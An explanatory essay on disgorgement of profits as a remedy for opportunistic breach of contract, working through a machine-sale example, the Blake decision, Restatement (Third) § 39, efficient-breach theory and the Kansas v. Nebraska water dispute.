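# Disgorgement of Profits from Opportunistic Breach of Contract

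## Contract remedies and what disgorgement takes

Disgorgement is an order to hand over the profit made from a wrong. A court measures it by the wrongdoer's gain rather than the victim's loss, so the sum can be large even when the victim has no measurable loss.

Courts have long and routinely ordered people who commit certain wrongs to give up their profits. English and Commonwealth lawyers call this order an account of profits. In *Attorney General v. Blake and Another* (2000), the House of Lords traced it through the English courts of equity, which made infringers of patents, copyrights and trade marks give up their profits and made trustees surrender any unauthorised gain from their position. The standard remedy for breach of contract is compensation, so someone who breaks a contract, covers the other side's loss and still comes out ahead has usually kept the difference. Counsel in *Blake*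 could not find an earlier decision that openly ordered an account of profits for breach of contract. The House held that a court may do so, but only exceptionally. In the United States, § 39 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of the Law of Restitution and Unjust Enrichment* (2011), a non-binding summary of the law, allows claims to the profits from some deliberate breaches. Lawyers and economists still disagree about whether these rules go too far or not far enough.

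The promisor is the party who owes the performance in question, and the promisee is the party entitled to it. In most contracts each party is both, so the labels depend on which promise was broken.

### One machine and two buyers

Suppose a manufacturer agrees to build a machine for a buyer, who pays the price of 90 in advance. The machine costs 80 to build and is worth 100 to the buyer, so each side expects to gain 10. Before delivery, a third party offers the manufacturer 130 for the same machine, and the manufacturer has no time to build another. These figures are adapted from an example in Parisi, Porat and Bix (2024). *Opportunistic Breach of Contract* calls a sale to the higher bidder a gain-seeking breach, because the seller breaks the contract to take a better opportunity. In a loss-avoiding breach, a party breaks the contract because performing it has become a burden.

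The ordinary remedy is expectation damages, which put the promisee in the financial position it would have been in had the contract been performed. The buyer has already paid but did not receive a machine worth 100, so the seller owes it 100. The seller has received 90 from the buyer and 130 from the third party, for a total of 220. After subtracting the 80 it spent building the machine and the 100 in damages, the seller keeps 40. It would have earned 10 by performing.

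*Efficient Breach* (Klass, 2014) describes two smaller measures, part of a classification that Lon Fuller and William Perdue made famous in 1936. Reliance damages put the promisee back where it would have been without the contract. Restitution returns any benefit the promisee directly gave the promisor. If the buyer has spent nothing beyond the price, both measures come to 90. The seller refunds the price and keeps 50, and the buyer gets nothing for its lost bargain.

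Disgorgement is measured by the seller's gain. The seller hands over the 130 that the third party paid and keeps the buyer's 90. After building costs of 80, it has 10 left, exactly what it would have earned by performing. The buyer ends 40 ahead. This differs from restitution in Fuller and Perdue's sense, because the 130 came from a third party rather than the buyer. The terminology can still be confusing. The text of § 39 uses "restitution" for the handing over of profit, while Lord Nicholls, who gave the leading speech in *Blake*, avoided the phrase "restitutionary damages" because he found it unhappy.

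The advance payment changes how much the seller is ordered to pay, but not how much each party ends up with. If the price were due only on delivery, expectation damages would be 10, the buyer's lost gain, and disgorgement would be 40, the amount by which the third party's price exceeds the contract price. The seller would again keep 40 after paying damages, or 10 after disgorgement.

A promisor can also gain from breach by avoiding a cost. Suppose there is no third party, but more expensive materials raise the cost of the machine from 80 to 110 before work starts. The seller would lose 20 by building it, but only 10 by refusing and paying damages of 100. The unspent 110 is saved expenditure, which § 39 counts among the profits of breach. An order for the whole 110 would leave the seller with a loss of 20, the same as if it had built the machine. The arithmetic is the same as with the 130,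 but there is less agreement on the remedy. Parisi and colleagues would take some or all of the profit when a seller breaches to pursue a better offer, but would keep ordinary damages when it breaches to avoid a loss.

### Orders to perform and the price of a release

Specific performance is a court order to do what the contract requires. If the promise was not to do something, the equivalent is an injunction. English courts readily order specific performance for sales of land and sometimes for sales of goods, because money is not always an adequate substitute. Under such an order, the seller of the machine delivers it and keeps its 10. If the buyer then resells the machine to a third party for 130, the buyer ends with 40, and the machine still reaches the person who will pay most for it.

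That resale may not happen. Parisi and colleagues, who rely on the possibility, concede that the seller may be the only one who knows who the third party is, and that some goods cannot be resold and some services cannot be transferred. Without a resale, the buyer keeps a machine worth 100 to it, and 30 of possible value is lost. An order to perform also has to come in time. Once the seller has delivered the machine to the third party, a court may have nothing left to order. The House of Lords gave the example of confidential information that someone publishes before the other side can get to court.

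A seller who expects a court to order performance can offer to pay the buyer for a release. The buyer will want at least 100, the machine's value to it, and the seller will pay no more than 130. Any figure in between leaves both better off than delivery without a resale; at 115, each ends with 25. The same range is available if the seller expects to have to disgorge its profits, because it can then profit from the third party only with the buyer's consent. If the seller expects to pay only expectation damages, there is no such range, because it can breach without consent and pay 100 in damages, so it won't offer more than that for a release.

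Bargains of this sort can break down. In *Let Us Never Blame a Contract Breaker* (2009), Richard Posner, then a federal appeals judge and a leading advocate of the economic analysis of law, describes the parties as a bilateral monopoly, in which each can deal only with the other. Each pushes for a larger share, so the haggling is costly and may fail. If it fails here, the 30 is lost. How often that happens is an empirical question, and much of the case against disgorgement depends on the answer.

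Negotiating damages equal the fee that the parties would reasonably have agreed for release from the obligation. They are also called *Wrotham Park* damages, after an English case reported in 1974, in which a developer built houses in breach of a covenant over the land. The houses had not reduced the value of the neighbouring land at all, and the judge declined, for social and economic reasons, to order their demolition. He instead awarded five per cent of the developer's expected profit, as the sum that the claimants could reasonably have demanded for relaxing the covenant.

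For the machine, this method gives damages between 100 and 130. At 115, the seller keeps 25, which is more than it would have earned by performing. The share awarded in *Wrotham Park* was smaller: five per cent, which on the 30 at stake here would add 1.5 to the buyer's 100 and leave the seller with 38.5. Negotiating damages therefore take the promisor's gain into account without necessarily removing much of it. They also differ from a real negotiation, because a real buyer could have refused.

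| What happens | Seller pays buyer | Seller ends with | Buyer ends with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery, buyer keeps the machine | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Delivery, buyer resells for 130 | 0 | 10 | 40 |
| Breach, refund of the price | 90 | 50 | 0 |
| Breach, expectation damages | 100 | 40 | 10 |
| Breach, negotiating damages set at 115 | 115 | 25 | 25 |
| Breach, disgorgement | 130 | 10 | 40 |

### Punitive damages

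Punitive damages are added to compensation and are not tied to the wrongdoer's gain. Posner (1988) gave an illustration in *Patton v. Mid-Continent Systems, Inc*, while striking out a punitive award. Mid-Continent, which ran a credit card for truck drivers, had licensed a rival truck stop inside a territory it had promised to two operators. A jury awarded the operators and their companies $2.25 million in punitive damages, which the trial judge cut to $100,000. Posner supposed that the breach had raised Mid-Continent's profits by $150,000 and cost the operators $75,000. After paying compensation, the company would be $75,000 ahead. The $100,000 award would then put it $25,000 behind, so a company that foresaw the award would not have committed the breach.

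On the same figures, disgorgement would be $150,000 instead of the $75,000, and would leave the company neither ahead nor behind. Under § 39 the promisee must choose between damages and profit. The House of Lords drew a similar contrast from *Snepp v. United States* (1980), in which the US Supreme Court took the proceeds of a book that a former CIA employee had published without clearance. That order reached only money attributable to the breach, so it could not make him pay a sum vastly disproportionate to his gain. American courts are much warier of punitive damages in contract. The general rule, as Parisi and colleagues report it, allows them only where the breach is also a tort, a civil wrong independent of the contract. Whether disgorgement is itself a punishment is a harder question than the arithmetic suggests, because the buyer of the machine ends up 30 better off than it would have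 been with delivery alone.

### Efficient breach and two meanings of "opportunistic"

A breach is efficient when the promisor gains more from it than the promisee loses, so that the promisor could pay full damages and still profit. Selling the machine for 130 is efficient because the buyer loses something it values at 100. According to Klass, Robert Birmingham introduced the theory in 1970 and Posner's 1972 textbook made it influential. The theory is attractive because expectation damages deter inefficient breaches and allow efficient ones without a judge having to decide which are which. An offer of 95 is above the contract price, but a seller who accepted it and paid damages of 100 would end with 5 instead of 10, so the seller delivers. Breach leaves the seller better off only if the offer exceeds 100, and a third party who offers more than 100 very probably values the machine more than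 the buyer does. Disgorgement removes the seller's reason to accept any offer, however high, unless the buyer agrees to a release.

Scholars use "opportunistic breach" in different senses. Parisi and colleagues apply it to every gain-seeking breach. Posner and the drafters of § 39 each use it more narrowly, but in different ways.

Posner treats opportunism as the opposite of efficiency. In the *Patton* opinion, he describes an opportunistic promisor as one who wants the benefit of the bargain without bearing its agreed cost, and who exploits the weaknesses of compensation to get it. Courts often award interest below market rates, and the winner cannot recover its lawyers' fees. His later article gives a clear example, though he discusses it under the heading of good faith. A builder finishes a swimming pool before the customer has paid anything. The customer, knowing that the builder is desperate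 for cash and has nowhere else to get it, refuses to pay unless the builder accepts less. The customer is exploiting the builder's exposure after performance, not responding to a better use for the pool. Posner would have courts refuse to enforce the reduced price.

Under § 39, a breach is opportunistic if it is deliberate and profitable, and damages do not adequately protect what the contract promised. The usual sign of inadequacy is that the promisee could not use the damages to buy a full equivalent elsewhere. It does not matter whether the promisor took advantage of anyone's exposure or whether a third party had a better use for the goods.

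The two definitions can give different results for the seller of the machine. If it sells for 130 and promptly pays the buyer 100, it is not an opportunist in Posner's sense, because it has borne the whole cost of its choice. It would be one if it kept both payments and counted on the buyer to find a lawsuit too expensive. Under § 39, prompt payment does not settle the matter. If the buyer can get an equivalent machine for its 100, the claim to the profit ordinarily fails. If the machine is one of a kind, the sale can be both efficient and opportunistic under § 39. Both definitions depend on some failure of compensation, but Posner's concerns the cost and delay of collecting money, while § 39's concerns whether the money can buy an equivalent.

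### A price or an obligation

The efficient-breach theory draws on an older idea, which Posner takes from Oliver Wendell Holmes, that a contract is an option to perform or pay. On that view, the seller of the machine promised either to deliver it or to pay 100, so a seller who pays the 100 has not broken the contract. Critics answer that the buyer bargained for a machine, and that letting the seller substitute money at will changes what was promised.

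Disgorgement fits neither description neatly. Unlike specific performance, which is backed by fines and contempt of court, it leaves the seller physically free to sell to the third party. But the amount the seller must pay for doing so rises with the offer, to 130 for an offer of 130 and 200 for an offer of 200, so the seller ends with 10 whether it performs or breaches. It therefore has no financial reason either to break the contract or to keep it, though a seller with some hope of escaping detection would still have a reason to breach. This leaves open whether disgorgement turns a priced option into an obligation, or is still a price, set at the point where a promisor who thinks only of money is indifferent.

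## The case for compensating the loss and leaving the profit

Holmes stated the compensation-only position bluntly. In *The Common Law* (1881), in a passage that Parisi and colleagues quote, he wrote that all binding promises have just one legal effect in common, which is that a promisor owes damages if what it promised fails to happen. He reasoned that the law does not interfere until performance falls due, so the promisor is "free to break his contract if he chooses". In 1897 he added that the duty to keep a contract is only a prediction that you must pay damages if you break it.

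The American Law Institute took a similar position in its *Restatement (Second) of Contracts* (1981), thirty years before § 39. In the introductory note on remedies, it described the law's traditional goal as compensating the promisee, not compelling the promisor. It did not distinguish wilful breaches from others, and accepted that a party "may find it advantageous to refuse to perform" if it still has a net gain after fully compensating the other party. An accompanying note on the economics discusses a party whose contract has become unprofitable. Parisi and colleagues infer that the theory originally concerned parties who breach to avoid a loss, not to take a better offer.

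Neither statement settles how much the promisor should pay, because the promisor would be just as free to choose under disgorgement. Setting the payment at the promisee's loss needs further argument.

### Higher bidders and the price of consent

The economic argument is that disgorgement can keep the machine from the third party, who would pay 30 more than it is worth to the first buyer. The first buyer could correct that by reselling the machine, but Parisi and colleagues point out that resale cannot undo waste in production. If the machine costs 110 to build and is worth 100, building it wastes 10. Production can also be wasteful when a buyer finds a cheaper supplier. Suppose the buyer has not yet paid the 90, and another maker offers the machine for 70. The buyer can pay the first seller 10 for its lost profit and still be 10 better off. If the buyer has to keep the contract, the first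 seller spends 80 building a machine that another maker could have supplied for 70 or less. This is one reason Parisi and colleagues favour disgorgement more strongly against sellers than against buyers.

The seller can also buy a release from the original buyer and then sell the machine to the third party. *The Myth of Efficient Breach* (Markovits and Schwartz 2011) defends expectation damages but calls the usual efficiency argument for them vacuous. If bargaining costs nothing, the parties reach the efficient result under any remedy, so the argument about transfers depends on how much it costs to negotiate a release.

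Markovits and Schwartz, like Posner, think negotiating a release is expensive, because the seller resists harder as the buyer demands more. A laboratory experiment by Maria Bigoni and colleagues, summarised by Parisi and colleagues, supports them in part. Participants had to perform unless the other side agreed to cancel in return for payment. Negotiating was free and cancelling always raised the joint payoff by the same amount, but the pairs did not capture all the available surplus. Promisees were more than ten times as likely to refuse to negotiate when the promisor was pursuing a gain as when it was avoiding a loss, and those who agreed to cancel obtained a premium 60 per cent higher. When both sides were willing to negotiate, the reason for the breach did not affect how often they reached a deal.

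The worry about hold-out is thus most serious for the breaches that disgorgement mainly targets. The experiment does not show how much value firms would lose in practice, since a tenfold ratio may start from a small number and a firm may care less than a laboratory subject about why the other side wants to leave. Damages also have drawbacks, because the parties can fight over what the machine was worth. William Dodge argued in 1999 that pushing the promisor to negotiate a release is more efficient than letting it breach and pay damages. The parties can also avoid later haggling by agreeing on a release fee in the contract.

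Letting the seller choose whether to perform works only if damages equal the buyer's loss. If a court would award 92 for a machine worth 100 to the buyer, the seller would profit by breaching and selling it for 95 to someone who may value it less than the buyer does.

### Who should have the extra 30

A second objection is that disgorgement overpays the promisee. E. Allan Farnsworth, who wrote a standard American treatise, considered it fundamental that damages should not leave the injured party better off than performance would have. Disgorgement would leave the buyer of the machine 30 better off than performance.

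The extra 30 replaces a lost opportunity if the buyer knew about the third party and could have resold the machine, but it is a windfall if the buyer would never have found the third party.

Another reply is that the buyer pays for its share of the profit through the contract price. A seller who may have to give up its profits will charge more at the outset, so Parisi and colleagues see the buyer's larger share as something it has bought. That answers the complaint only if the parties knew the remedy when they set the price. The buyer may also have little reason to pay more, because damages of 100 already leave it as well off as delivery, and a right to 130 is a bet on whether a better offer turns up. Parisi and colleagues favour disgorgement for gain-seeking breach, but they concede that as insurance it would appeal only to a buyer who likes risk. If damages fall short of the buyer's real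 loss, though, some of the profit makes up the difference, and the windfall is smaller than it looks.

### What informed parties would have chosen

The legal economists Steven Shavell and Richard Craswell base their defence of expectation damages on what the parties would probably have chosen. As Parisi and colleagues summarise him, Shavell begins with the incompleteness of contracts, since nobody writes down what should happen in every event. He argues that if the parties had settled the remedy in advance, they would generally have picked expectation damages. A seller who pays those damages therefore does what a complete contract would have allowed. Shavell accepts that breach can be immoral when the damages are less than the promisee's expectation, so his defence openly assumes full compensation.

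Craswell uses the same reasoning against the claim that the buyer has an absolute right to performance. If a damages remedy makes the contract more valuable to the two parties together, they would probably have chosen it, in which case the buyer never acquired the stronger right. The buyer pays a lower price in return for the weaker right.

Shavell's own analysis limits the conclusion. Both parties have reason to fear a contract that compels the seller to make goods after costs have soared. That danger does not arise when the property already exists, and he thought the parties would then tend to prefer specific performance. The argument therefore gives little support to a seller who promises an existing house and then conveys it to a higher bidder.

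Parisi and colleagues add that the seller knows better than the buyer how likely a better offer is and how hard it intends to look for one. At any given discount, the sellers keenest to have the right to breach are those most likely to use it. A buyer who realises this may refuse to sell the right at all. The problem is smaller for breach prompted by rising costs, because neither side wants costs to rise. The parties might therefore agree to compensation alone for loss-avoiding breach and a stronger remedy for gain-seeking breach, though this is a prediction from theory, not a finding about real contracts.

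American courts do not treat a clause calling for specific performance as binding on them, so the absence of such a clause is weak evidence of what the parties wanted. The official commentary to the Uniform Commercial Code, the model statute behind most American sales law, is evidence against Shavell and Craswell's view. According to the commentary, the essential purpose of a commercial contract is actual performance, and business people do not bargain merely for "a promise plus the right to win a lawsuit".

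*The Myth of Optimal Expectation Damages* (Arnold, Dixon and colleagues, 2020) reports that theorists within law and economics now also attack expectation damages, which it describes as the casebook answer to which measure is best. A review of the article in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, finds the standard defence circular, because the "appropriate" precautions against breach that expectation damages are supposed to produce usually turn out to be whatever precautions those damages would produce. An argument based on what the parties themselves would choose avoids this circularity but needs evidence of that choice.

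### Deliver the goods or transfer the gain

Markovits and Schwartz try to show that the buyer loses nothing by accepting damages. In their example, a product costs 6 to make, the first buyer values it at 10, and a second buyer later bids 12. If the first buyer has a right to specific performance, the price is 8 and the first buyer gains 2 from delivery. The second bid creates another 2 for the seller and first buyer to share. With equal bargaining power, the first buyer receives 1 of that for releasing the seller, so each ends with 3.

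If the buyer had no right to specific performance, competition would lower the price from 8 to 7. At a price of 8, the seller would pay damages of 2, sell for 12 and keep 4, which looks like the unfairness that critics complain of. A rival seller could win the buyer's custom by charging 7.50, and others would undercut that until the price reached 7. The buyer's damages would then be 10 minus 7, and each side would again end with 3, because the buyer would get its share of the second bid through the lower price. Markovits and Schwartz extend the result to disgorgement, because a seller who faces it would also have to buy a release.

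In the example, the second bid is certain. If there were only an even chance of a bid, the price would fall by 0.50 instead of 1, and the two contracts would still be worth the same to each side. Markovits and Schwartz conclude that sophisticated parties would choose damages, because the stronger remedy gains the buyer nothing on average and adds the cost of haggling over a release.

They then reinterpret the seller's promise as a promise either to deliver or to pay the buyer the gain that delivery would have brought. They call this the dual performance hypothesis. Under it, a seller who pays has performed, and a seller breaches only by neither delivering nor paying. Because no such breach is efficient, they conclude that "efficient breach" is a myth. They have no moral objection to a sanction above ordinary damages for a seller who does neither.

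Critics have long doubted that buyers mean to accept payment in place of delivery. Frederick Pollock wrote in 1881 that a man who orders a coat from his tailor wants the coat, "not an insurance against not having the coat". Shiffrin (2012), in *Must I Mean What You Think I Should Have Said?*, finds Markovits and Schwartz's reading of the contract ingenious but unpersuasive. Experiments also support the critics. In one, a majority of Israeli students preferred a promise to deliver over a promise to deliver or pay. Markovits and Schwartz answer that students are not firms, and that other experimenters told their subjects that non-delivery was a breach, which assumes the point in dispute. These replies weaken the evidence against their reading but are not evidence for it. A seller who wants the choice can also write "deliver or pay" into the contract, and the buyer can then ask for a lower price.

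Their defence is explicitly conditional on the parties understanding their contract and on a court being able to learn what performance was worth and award all of it. They accept that a right to performance becomes desirable if courts cannot do this. Their position is therefore closer to § 39 than their title suggests, because § 39 applies only where damages do not adequately protect the promisee. They would also let parties contract for disgorgement, but would not make it the default. The cost of hold-out does not depend on accurate damages in the same way, since haggling over a release is expensive even if a court would have got the damages wrong.

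### Breach as adjustment

In *A Relational Critique of the Third Restatement of Restitution § 39*, the English contract scholar David Campbell (2011) objects to treating breach as a wrong. He draws on Ian Macneil's relational theory of contract, which studies contracts as part of continuing cooperation between businesses. In Campbell's account, the typical contract-breaker breaches because its costs have risen unexpectedly and it needs a way out of an agreement that was a mistake, not to take a higher bid.

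Expectation damages require something of both sides. The promisee must mitigate, usually by buying a substitute elsewhere, and the promisor must pay any extra cost. Campbell argues that mitigation makes sense because it protects the promisee as cheaply as possible. If protecting the promisee were the law's only aim, the promisor could simply pay for a larger loss. Many promisees buy elsewhere and never sue, which he regards as the law working rather than businesses ignoring it.

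It is therefore a mistake to call the breach a wrong. By default, Campbell says, a contract gives the promisee the security of compensation, not a right to stop the promisor from acting without consent. A promisee who wants more can ask for it and pay. A steelmaker that had to give up its profits after a breach might arrange two suppliers of iron ore instead of one, and would charge its buyers for the expense. Someone buying special steel to shield a nuclear installation might gladly pay, but a buyer of ordinary steel would not. If the law made disgorgement the default, sellers would compete by offering cheaper contracts that excluded it.

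Campbell's own account of what the parties believe weakens his argument. He concedes that most of them contract, and are advised to contract, on the understanding that promises must be kept. He also cites a 1992 survey by David Baumer and Patricia Marschall, whose respondents overwhelmingly rejected the idea that a trading partner may ethically breach to take a better deal. His claim about what the parties agreed is really a claim about what the law supplies when they have not thought about remedies, and the dispute is about whether the law should supply something else.

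Campbell tests § 39 on a seller who agrees to deliver standard steel for $1 million. The seller's factory burns down, and making the steel itself would now cost $1.5 million. The market price is $1.1 million, so the seller breaches and pays the buyer $100,000 in damages. Campbell sees nothing in § 39 to stop the buyer from also claiming, as saved expenditure, the other $400,000 the seller would have lost by making the steel. But the claim ordinarily fails when, as here, the buyer can use its damages to get identical steel. The $400,000 figure is also doubtful, because unless the contract required the seller to make the steel itself, it could have bought the steel for $1.1 million and delivered it, at the same loss of $100,000.

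Campbell calls the exclusion inconsistent because, if breach is a wrong from which nobody should profit, the buyer's access to a substitute should not excuse it. This objection is fair against a rule based only on the wrongness of breach, but weaker against one based on the inadequacy of damages.

Campbell also expects gain-based remedies to unsettle commerce, as Lord Hobhouse warned in his dissent in *Blake*. Courts that reserve such remedies for exceptional cases must say which cases are exceptional and how much to award, and Campbell finds that English judges have done neither successfully. In one case about land, the court's test for a hypothetical release fee was that it "has to feel right". This objection applies even where damages are inadequate, because a business still has to price its liability. It is weaker if the test for a gain-based remedy is whether damages are adequate, since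 courts have long applied that test before ordering specific performance. The parties can also remove the uncertainty by naming the remedy in the contract, but Campbell himself says that most do not see the need.

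## The American rule on opportunistic breach

Under § 39, the breach must be deliberate, it must yield a profit, and damages must be inadequate. A breach rarely meets all three conditions, according to the official comments quoted in *Disgorgement of Defendant's Gains from "Opportunistic" Breach of Contract* (Hayward, 2017). The rule takes effect in a state only if judges there adopt it.

Andrew Kull, the law professor who drafted § 39, presented an earlier version to the American Law Institute's members in May 2005. In the debate, recorded in the Institute's *Proceedings 2005* (2006), he called the section "something of an innovation". Courts had taken profits from contract-breakers before, but he knew of no earlier statement of a general rule.

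### The pattern in the earlier cases

Some of the earlier cases concerned land. In *Laurin v. DeCarolis Construction Co.* (1977), which Hayward describes, a Massachusetts seller contracted to sell a plot and then removed and sold gravel from it. Removing the gravel might barely lower the plot's market value, so a seller who paid only for that drop could keep most of the proceeds. The court instead awarded the buyer the value of the gravel, $6,480. In *May v. Muroff* (1986), a Florida buyer recovered the $240,000 that the seller had made by selling fill from the land, whereas compensatory damages would have been $122,067.

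A New York court took a similar approach to a promise not to compete in *Y.J.D. Restaurant Supply Co. v. Dib* (1979). The defendant had agreed to stay out of the trade within five blocks for three years. He broke the agreement and later sold the competing business at a profit of $35,500. The plaintiff could not prove its losses because too many other things affected its sales, so the court awarded it the $35,500.

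Kull thought that promisors like these were exploiting weaknesses in the law of damages. He compared them to someone who uses another person's property without asking and then tells the owner to prove a loss. The comments to § 39 describe the same abuse in contracts, where a promisor liable only for damages could accept the full price and deliver less than it promised. Kull told the meeting that the law of restitution favors a negotiated release, so a party who finds performance unexpectedly expensive should ask what the other side would accept.

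### Deliberate breach

Kull wanted the word "deliberate" to exclude accidental breaches. He mentioned a Louisiana brokerage firm that broke a contract by mistake and made a windfall without injuring the other side, and he saw nothing in that case to deter.

It is harder to decide whether a breach is deliberate when the parties dispute what the contract allows. Suppose the seller of the machine believes that a clause lets it cancel, sells to the third party, and then loses in court. The seller meant to make the sale but may not have meant to break the contract. Mark Gergen, a Texas law professor, asked Kull to settle the point. Two other members, R. Nicholas Gimbel and Guy Miller Struve, argued that a breach should count as deliberate only if the promisor knew it was a breach.

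The published comments set a lower bar. As the U.S. Supreme Court majority explained in *Kansas v. Nebraska* (2015), they equate deliberate breach with conscious wrongdoing, which includes acting despite a known risk of violating someone's rights. Negligence and unsuccessful attempts to perform do not count. The seller of the machine could therefore lose its profit if it knew that its reading of the clause might be wrong. This test is wide for businesses, which often act on uncertain legal advice, so the other conditions matter more in limiting the remedy.

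### Profit, including money not spent

Under § 39, a breach is profitable if it leaves the promisor better off than performance would have, after subtracting the damages the promisor could owe. Selling the machine to the third party for 130 meets this condition, but selling it for 95 does not.

A promisor can meet the condition while losing money. Under the section's wording, a seller who refuses to build the machine after costs rise to 110 breaches profitably, because it loses 10 less than it would by performing. Marvin Gray, a member from Washington state, objected to this part of the draft. He saw a difference between taking the proceeds of a better deal and making a promisor bear the losses it would have suffered by performing.

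The draft did protect some promisors of this kind. In one illustration, a seller faces a sudden rise in costs and supplies a commercially reasonable substitute. Kull said that the law does not condemn this breach, though it is deliberate, because damages are an adequate remedy. The definition of profit does not exempt a promisor who is merely cutting its losses, so the protection depends on the adequacy of damages.

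Gray also questioned an illustration drawn from *Peevyhouse v. Garland Coal & Mining Co.* (1962), an Oklahoma case. In the illustration, a mining company saves $25,000 by breaking its promise to restore someone's land, although the work would not raise the land's market value. Gray thought the landowner should recover the cost of hiring someone else to do the work, just as a homeowner who orders an ugly colour scheme is entitled to get it. Kull agreed that a court could award that cost, but noted that some judges refuse because they consider the work wasteful. He argued that this objection does not apply if the landowner claims the company's saving instead. On Gray's approach, damages cover the full cost of substitute performance, so § 39 adds nothing. How often promisees need the section therefore depends partly on how generously courts measure ordinary damages.

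### What damages can buy

The remaining condition is that damages be inadequate, which ordinarily depends on whether the promisee can buy a full equivalent, according to the text in Open Casebook's *Restatement (3d) Restitution 36, 38 and 39*. This condition excludes most sales of ordinary goods, but Parisi and colleagues omit it when they describe § 39 as covering "deliberate and profitable" breaches.

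If the buyer can use its damages to buy a replacement machine, it has what it wanted, and the seller's extra profit came from the third party. Even if the seller breached deliberately, it did not exploit any weakness in the remedy.

The market price also limits what such a seller can gain. If similar machines now cost 130, a court that awards the cost of a replacement will award 130, leaving the seller with the 10 it would have earned anyway. If similar machines still cost 100, the third party would probably pay this seller 130 only if it was in a hurry or had not looked around. Peter Linzer, another Texas law professor, told the American Law Institute meeting that examples of efficient breach tend to assume a large price gap that nobody else exploits, a point he credited to Macneil. A seller of standard goods will therefore seldom have much profit to give up, so the section matters mainly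 for things without a close substitute.

The comments suggest testing whether damages are adequate by asking whether a court would have granted an injunction or ordered performance if the promisee had sued in time. *Snepp v. United States* (1980) is the leading example. Snepp, a former CIA employee, had agreed to submit his writing for review before publishing it. The government conceded that his book revealed no classified information, so it had no loss to claim. But Hayward thinks a court would probably have stopped publication until the review was done, and money could not restore the chance to review a book already on sale.

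*Snepp*, however, involved a CIA employee's duty of secrecy, which is unusual. The comments to § 39 compare the contract rights it protects to rights already protected outside contract, such as those against misappropriation and breach of confidence. The duty in *Snepp* is close to those rights, so the case is weaker support for disgorgement when ordinary commercial contracts are breached.

The Restatement applies the same reasoning to more routine promises. In one illustration, a tenant takes a year's lease for $100,000, agrees not to sublet, and then sublets for $110,000. The landlord probably cannot prove a loss but can claim the extra $10,000. In another, a customer buys a car for $5,000 and agrees to sell it back to the dealer for $4,000 if he wants to sell it within two years. A month later he sells it to someone else for $10,000. The dealer has lost a commission of $400 but can claim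 $6,000.

The dealer's recovery is hard to justify as a remedy for inadequate damages, since a court could easily award the $400 and the dealer gets fifteen times that. It makes more sense if the dealer had a right to control the resale and the customer took that right without paying for it.

Contracts for services raised more doubts at the 2005 meeting. Gergen imagined a contractor who stops renovating Gergen's kitchen to take a better-paid job. Contract law would not compensate Gergen for the inconvenience or for his wife's distress, so he feared that the draft would entitle him to the contractor's profit on the second job. Candace Kovacic-Fleischer, a law professor from Washington, DC, answered that he could recover the extra cost of hiring another contractor at short notice.

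Michael Risinger pointed out more broadly that contract law deliberately leaves some losses uncompensated, notably those the promisor had no reason to foresee. If every such gap made damages inadequate, almost any profitable breach could qualify for disgorgement. The test in the final text is whether damages will buy an equivalent of the *performance*, and it does not mention the promisee's other losses. That favours Kovacic-Fleischer's answer, because the contractor promised a finished kitchen and someone else can finish it.

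### Fire protection that the city did not receive

The Restatement bases one illustration on *City of New Orleans v. Firemen's Charitable Association* (1891), which concerned a promise to guard against a risk. In the illustration, a city pays for a fire service with a set number of firefighters, horses and wagons, and learns after the contract has ended that the service deliberately supplied fewer. The city suffered no loss from the shortfall, but the fire service saved $100,000, and the city can claim all of it under § 39.

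Kull had told members that the illustrations were all based on real cases and did not recommend how life ought to be organised. In this one, he kept the facts of the real case but reversed the court's decision.

Martin Evans, a New York judge, thought the illustration too hard on the firefighters. They had risked heavy liability if a fire got out of control, so he saw the $100,000 as a kind of insurance premium. Kull replied that a fire brigade is not an insurance company and might have no assets to pay for a disaster. He added that the parties had negotiated a separate price for each item, down to the horses and the feet of hose. His point about the prices is stronger, because it shows that the city paid for men and equipment it never got. The saving roughly measures that overpayment, whether or not a fire broke out.

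### Choosing between damages and profit

Michael Marks Cohen, a New York member, told the meeting that some courts had awarded both damages and profits. Kull was less impressed by those decisions, and the final text does not follow them.

Another New York member, Sheldon Raab, wanted the section to allow a claim to profits only if specific performance was unavailable or insufficient. Kull thought the question seldom arose, because a promisee usually claims profits when it is too late to order performance. He saw a danger that a promisee might watch a breach take place and then sue for the larger sum, but doubted that it was realistic. The final text does not deal with it.

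The 2005 draft contained two exceptions that the final text omits. One barred the claim if the contract allowed the promisor to choose between performing and paying. A court can still reach that result by interpreting the contract, since a promisor who takes a permitted option has not broken its promise. The other barred the claim to the extent that it would give the promisee an inappropriate windfall. The U.S. Supreme Court has since cited the published comments to support awarding only part of the profit.

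Ray Madoff, a Massachusetts law professor, worried that companies would use the section against consumers. A customer who switches telephone companies saves the remaining payments, and the first company might claim that saving. Kull doubted that such cases would arise, because telephone companies already protect themselves in their contracts. The final text contains no exemption for consumers.

### Water from the Republican River

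*Kansas v. Nebraska* tested the section in a dispute between states. Kansas, Nebraska and Colorado had divided the water of the Republican River in a compact that Congress approved in 1943. Under a 2002 settlement, Nebraska had to count groundwater pumping against its share to the extent that it reduced the river's flow. Nebraska waited a year and a half before amending its water law. The plans it eventually adopted called for only a 5 per cent cut in pumping, left local boards composed mainly of irrigators in charge, and set no penalty for missing the target. In 2005 and 2006, Nebraska exceeded its share by 70,869 acre-feet, or about 17 per cent. An acre-foot of water covers an acre of land to a depth of one foot.

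Both states accepted that Kansas had lost $3.7 million. Water was worth much more on Nebraska's farmland than on Kansas's, so Nebraska's gain was probably several times as large. Nebraska could therefore pay for Kansas's loss and still profit from the breach. The special master, whom the U.S. Supreme Court had appointed to hear the evidence, recommended that Nebraska also hand over $1.8 million of its gain, and six justices agreed.

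Nebraska argued that § 39 did not apply because it had not deliberately broken the compact. The majority accepted that the breach was not deliberate, but found that Nebraska had "recklessly gambled with Kansas's rights". It noted that the comments to § 39 treat such conduct much like deliberate breach. It then held that, whatever the rule for private contracts, the case for disgorgement was stronger between states that share a river. Nebraska was upstream and could physically take all the water it wanted, so damages alone would let it ignore the compact whenever it was willing to pay.

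Kansas received damages as well as part of the profit, so the order was not a straightforward application of § 39. The combined $5.5 million was less than Nebraska's gain. Even if that gain had been only twice Kansas's loss, Nebraska would have kept $1.9 million. Kansas suggested several higher figures, including one of roughly $25 million. The majority kept to the master's $1.8 million but admitted that it could not be sure how he had arrived at it. It considered a small award sufficient because Nebraska had since tightened its controls and stayed within its share.

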